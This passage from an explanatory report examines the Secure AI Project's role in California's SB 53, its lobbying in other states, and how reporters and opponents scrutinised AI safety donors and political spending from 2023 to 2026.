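The Secure AI Project clearly took an active part. It hired a lobbyist, signed the April letter, and put its name first on the July one, and Woodside served as its public spokesman. The notes for *What SB 53 Actually Does and What Comes Next in AI Policy*, a podcast interview with him from The Intelligence Horizon, call him "a lead advocate" for the bill. The Senate floor analysis names the three sponsors as the bill's source, which formally credits them with proposing it but does not show which of them wrote what.

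SB 53 would probably have existed without the Secure AI Project. Wiener had already carried SB 1047, two experienced sponsors had stayed with him, and the CalCompute and whistleblower provisions both came from that bill. The group's influence on the transparency duties is less clear. They closely match its main aim, but Wiener added them three weeks after the expert report, and no dated document found so far shows the group asking for them earlier. The group may have helped turn the report's general recommendations into legal text, and its detailed letter is consistent with that.

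The amendments better show the limits of its influence. In July the group had specifically defended the clause on explaining release decisions and the attorney general's power to update the definition of a large developer. Both had been removed by September. The audits, the toughest addition of the summer, came from the committee's staff and were also dropped. A sponsor may accept such losses to get a bill signed, so they do not prove that the group bargained badly.

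Anthropic's endorsement came too late to explain most of the bill's content, although committee staff noted that the company had recently proposed the $100 million revenue threshold adopted in July. The endorsement may have mattered more for the final votes and Newsom's signature, since it showed that a company subject to the law could accept it. Newsom also had a report from his own experts, and the legislative record doesn't show how much effect each had.

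### Work in other states

The Secure AI Project has since worked outside California. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports that the group and Encode hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other in early January, apparently in 2026. A spokesman for the group told the newspaper that it supported legislators of both parties and that much of the interest came from elected officials who had approached it. The group's 2024 tax return also listed federal legislation as an aim, but its documented work so far is in the states.

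## How reporters and opponents examined AI safety donors, 2023 to 2026

Most scrutiny of AI safety donors concerns a wider network of funders, think tanks and campaign groups, and few articles name the Secure AI Project. Two articles in the conservative Washington Examiner covered its staff and lobbying in 2026. *The AI Safety Racket*, published in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, attacked it. Politico (2026) mentioned it briefly in a story about Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California. Neither the Examiner nor The Dossier documents any gift to the group.

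The accusations against the wider network are still relevant to the Secure AI Project, because two of its founders worked for organisations at the centre of that network and its only known donor is one of the largest in the field.

### Open Philanthropy's fellows in Washington

In October 2023, more than a year before the Secure AI Project appeared, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (Bordelon, 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*). Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy paid the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022. Three senators who were leading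 work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

Politico also described Open Philanthropy's grants to two former employers of the founders. Georgetown's CSET, where Woodside had worked, received $55 million before its 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021. The Center for AI Safety, where both Woodside and Beckstead had worked, received $5.2 million in 2022.

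The critics in that article were mostly academics and ethics specialists, and several wanted stricter rules for the AI systems already in use. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that a focus on existential danger would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also argued that licensing advanced AI, which some people in the network favoured, would protect the few companies able to afford a licence. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that rules for frontier models would burden companies that have vast resources, and so help startups.

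Levine's reply fits SB 53 fairly well, since the law requires no licence and applies mainly to the largest developers. Raji's worry about priorities is harder to dismiss, because SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk but not bias or privacy.

There is some evidence that a small circle of donors sets the agenda. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied Congress for AI safety legislation, warned in an appeal on the EA Forum that it would have to close within 30 days because its field's traditional donors had declined to keep funding it. A few funders can evidently decide which advocacy groups survive. The Secure AI Project looks similarly vulnerable, because Tallinn's $520,000 makes up at least 70 per cent of its known income up to the end of the 2025 grant round.

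Donors have less power over laws than over the advocates they fund. Committee staff, Newsom's experts and trade associations all changed SB 53, and the Secure AI Project lost provisions it had defended. Donors probably have more influence earlier, when they determine which problems have full-time lobbyists.

### Sacks, OpenAI and the subpoenas

By 2025 the most prominent critics wanted less regulation. In November, Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump on AI, had blamed public distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He described a $1 billion effort by effective altruist billionaires and named Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of FTX, among its backers.

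The accusation is relevant to the Secure AI Project because its chief executive, Beckstead, had run FTX's Future Fund. But FTX collapsed more than a year before the group had any money, so it could not have funded the group directly. The administration was still attacking effective altruism in September 2026, when *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported the reply that these attacks distracted from growing public concern about AI.

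OpenAI pursued a narrower suspicion through the courts. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, was suing OpenAI over its restructuring, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with a subpoena at dinner time, according to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. Among other things, OpenAI asked for all his private communications about SB 53, which the legislature was still debating.

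Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas in October. He argued that Encode's support for Musk and its failure to fully disclose its funding raised legitimate questions, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone with a competing commercial interest. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics, and Encode refused to hand over documents. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly about the subpoenas that "this doesn't seem great".

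The two sides also disagreed about what OpenAI had wanted from SB 53. According to The Decoder, Kwon said the company had not opposed the bill and had only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards. OpenAI had asked Newsom's office to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU's code of practice. That is a form of harmonisation, but Calvin argued it could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from key requirements.

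No account found so far names the Secure AI Project as a recipient of a subpoena. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*, reported that a process server came to the home of Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog the Midas Project, on 19 August. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* names the groups Encode and CANI and describes the targets as critics of OpenAI's move towards a for-profit structure. That focus may explain why OpenAI pursued Encode but apparently not the Secure AI Project, which also sponsored SB 53, though recipients do not have to make subpoenas public.

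Calvin's denial about Musk did not fully answer Kwon, who had asked about any backer with a competing interest. Encode and the Secure AI Project were each due more than $500,000 from Tallinn, who had invested in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. These grants give OpenAI's question a firmer basis than the theory about Musk had, though they do not show that Anthropic directed either group.

### Tallinn's stake in Anthropic

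The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) identifies Tallinn and Moskovitz as early investors in Anthropic. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in 2021 and told Politico that any returns would go back into philanthropy. No similar pledge from Tallinn is known, and neither is the current size of his holding.

Tallinn's grant complies with the Secure AI Project's ban on corporate money, which does not cover shareholders' own gifts. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, could still create a conflict of interest, because Anthropic's shareholders could benefit if the law imposed new costs on rival developers.

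Several facts count against this as Tallinn's motive. He was funding SFF before the 2021 investment round, and he leaves many of the grant decisions to its evaluators. The speed limits and off-switches he favours would restrict Anthropic as well as its competitors.

The group can therefore accurately say that it takes no corporate money, but its donors may still have a financial interest in AI companies, as the only donor on record has had. Donations from people with such interests may soon grow much larger, because Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth.

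### The Washington Examiner and the Utah bill

The Secure AI Project received its most detailed press scrutiny over a bill in Utah. In January 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, introduced HB 286, which would have required AI companies to publish safety and child protection plans and report problems to the state. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* reported that the Secure AI Project hired Greg Curtis, a former Republican speaker of the Utah House, as a lobbyist and helped Encode commission a poll. One of the project's co-founders and an analyst also registered as lobbyists.

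The Examiner claimed that the group had "considerable links" to Moskovitz, a major Democratic donor. As evidence, it cited Beckstead's seven years at Open Philanthropy and the year or so that a colleague, Howie Lempel, spent there as a senior adviser. Beckstead left in 2021, and the article cites no grant from Moskovitz or his foundation. The Dossier nonetheless described the network behind the bill as "Moskovitz-funded".

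In a second article, published in April, the Washington Examiner pointed out that the group does not disclose its donors. But SFF had already published Tallinn's grant in 2025, and neither Examiner article mentions it. The newspaper knew of the fund, because its article *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* lists SFF among the funders of the Tarbell Center, which pays the salaries of reporters in major newsrooms. By concentrating on Beckstead's former employer, the Examiner missed the group's one documented donor, Tallinn, whose investment in Anthropic raises a more serious question than Beckstead's former job does.

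The Examiner's reporting on lobbying was stronger. Encode and the Secure AI Project used the same law firm in Nebraska, where together they spent nearly $50,000 from January to mid-March. In Tennessee they ran a campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety, a name that could mislead voters about who was behind it, since both groups are based outside the state. The Examiner also noted that Encode gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign days before he introduced HB 286, but it reported no such gift from the Secure AI Project.

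The Dossier argued that child safety was "window dressing" for a bill aimed at developers with more than $500 million in revenue, the same threshold as in SB 53. The bill, HB 286, did cover both child safety and large developers, but its supporters led with child safety. Utah Policy published a press release for the bill under the headline *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*.

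The White House opposed HB 286 too. Its officials pressed Fiefia to abandon the bill, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A one-sentence memo from the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), called the bill "unfixable". The bill died when the session ended in March.

Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported that 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that month, defending state AI laws as consistent with conservative principles. Their letter is the best reply to the claim that such bills are a left-wing project. Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, instead cited a poll in which 91 per cent of both Republicans and Democrats supported HB 286. Polls commissioned by a bill's backers are weaker evidence, because the wording of a question can greatly affect the answers.

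### The Bull Moose Project's $43 billion

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, made the largest claims about the donors in a 2026 report on effective altruist donors and the people behind Anthropic. Its executive summary, *The $43 Billion Machine*, does not name the Secure AI Project. But it accuses the network of copying SB 53 in five states, including Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, where the Secure AI Project had lobbied.

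According to the summary, these donors had deployed $5.9 billion and publicly committed another $37.8 billion. They had therefore not yet spent about 86 per cent of the headline figure.

The $5.9 billion almost certainly includes a great deal of giving unrelated to AI. About two thirds of it, $3.9 billion, is the summary's figure for all grants by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. That funder also supports other fields, for example through the scientific research grants Beckstead once managed, and its grants database listed "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" as a separate focus area. The funder also gave $1 million to The Argument, a magazine, for journalism on subjects such as economic growth. Because the summary does not separate AI grants from the rest, it cannot be used to estimate spending on AI safety, let alone lobbying.

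Accounts of the report's figures for political donations also differed. The summary puts the whole donor class's political giving at more than $611 million, with 99.8 per cent going to Democrats. In the press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, Buzzetti applied the 99.8 per cent only to Anthropic's founders, board and employees. The New York Post then described the $611 million as donations to candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. That description could easily lead readers to mistake spending on elections for spending on AI safety.

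The technology blog Pixel Envy called the Post's article deceptive and pointed out that it quoted the head of Build American AI, an industry-friendly campaign group, without explaining who funded the group. The Bull Moose Project also has its own interests, since it shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees. The Post's readers needed this information about both organisations, though the Bull Moose Project's ties do not make its figures wrong.

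### Undisclosed donors on both sides

Transformer, a publication that covers AI safety closely, criticised secret funding in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* (2026). The article examined Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The group had passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but must name their own donors. When a 501(c)(4) group gives to a super PAC, the public sees only the group's name. Anthropic had given Public First Action $20 million on the condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million came from other donors.

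Transformer found this hard to reconcile with the group's demand that AI companies be open. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who openly gave $500,000 to one of the connected super PACs, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

The industry's side uses undisclosed money too. Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, names its donors, but it also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) group that almost certainly has other, anonymous donors. Innovation Council Action, which supports the Trump administration's AI policy, is also a 501(c)(4). When Transformer wrote, however, only Public First Action, on the safety side, was passing undisclosed money on to super PACs, so the safety side was less open in this respect.

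The total amounts of secret money are impossible to compare. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark money groups before the 2026 midterm elections. That sum includes Anthropic's money, so it does not measure the opposition to safety laws. The balance also shifted during the year. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported in October that Leading the Future, which had started with more than $100 million, had received no new donations in the previous quarter, while safety PACs had become a major source of election money. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, also reported the surge in safety money that week.

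Transformer considered secrecy less of a problem for groups that only campaign on issues. The Secure AI Project has taken sides in an election, but there is no evidence that it has given money to a super PAC, so the strongest part of this criticism does not apply to it.

### The endorsement of Tom Steyer

Before California's primary in June 2026, the Secure AI Project endorsed Tom Steyer, a Democrat and former hedge fund manager who was paying for his own campaign for governor. The group's tax status allows it to endorse candidates. In a statement released by Steyer's campaign, Beckstead called him the only candidate with an explicit AI policy plan. Beckstead also praised Steyer's commitment to mandatory safety testing before products are released, minimum safety standards, and a sovereign wealth fund to share AI's economic benefits.

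These policies go well beyond the group's stated aims, and the first two are closer to SB 1047 than to the publication rules in SB 53. The endorsement suggests the group saw disclosure as a first step, or at least was willing to support much stronger regulation once a serious candidate proposed it.

It attracted little attention. Politico gave it one sentence, and there is no known published reaction from an opponent or a rival candidate. Critics who accuse the group of leaning left could cite it, but Beckstead's stated reasons all concerned AI, and there is no known record of the group spending money on the race.

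Maxwell (2026) reported in *Trump-Endorsed Steve Hilton Wins Second Spot For California Governor Behind Becerra* that Steyer finished behind Xavier Becerra, a fellow Democrat, and Steve Hilton, a Republican, and so did not qualify for the two-candidate November election. Becerra won that election, according to Kuang (2026) in *It’s official*. The Secure AI Project had endorsed an opponent of Becerra, and the next California bill it sponsors will probably need his signature.
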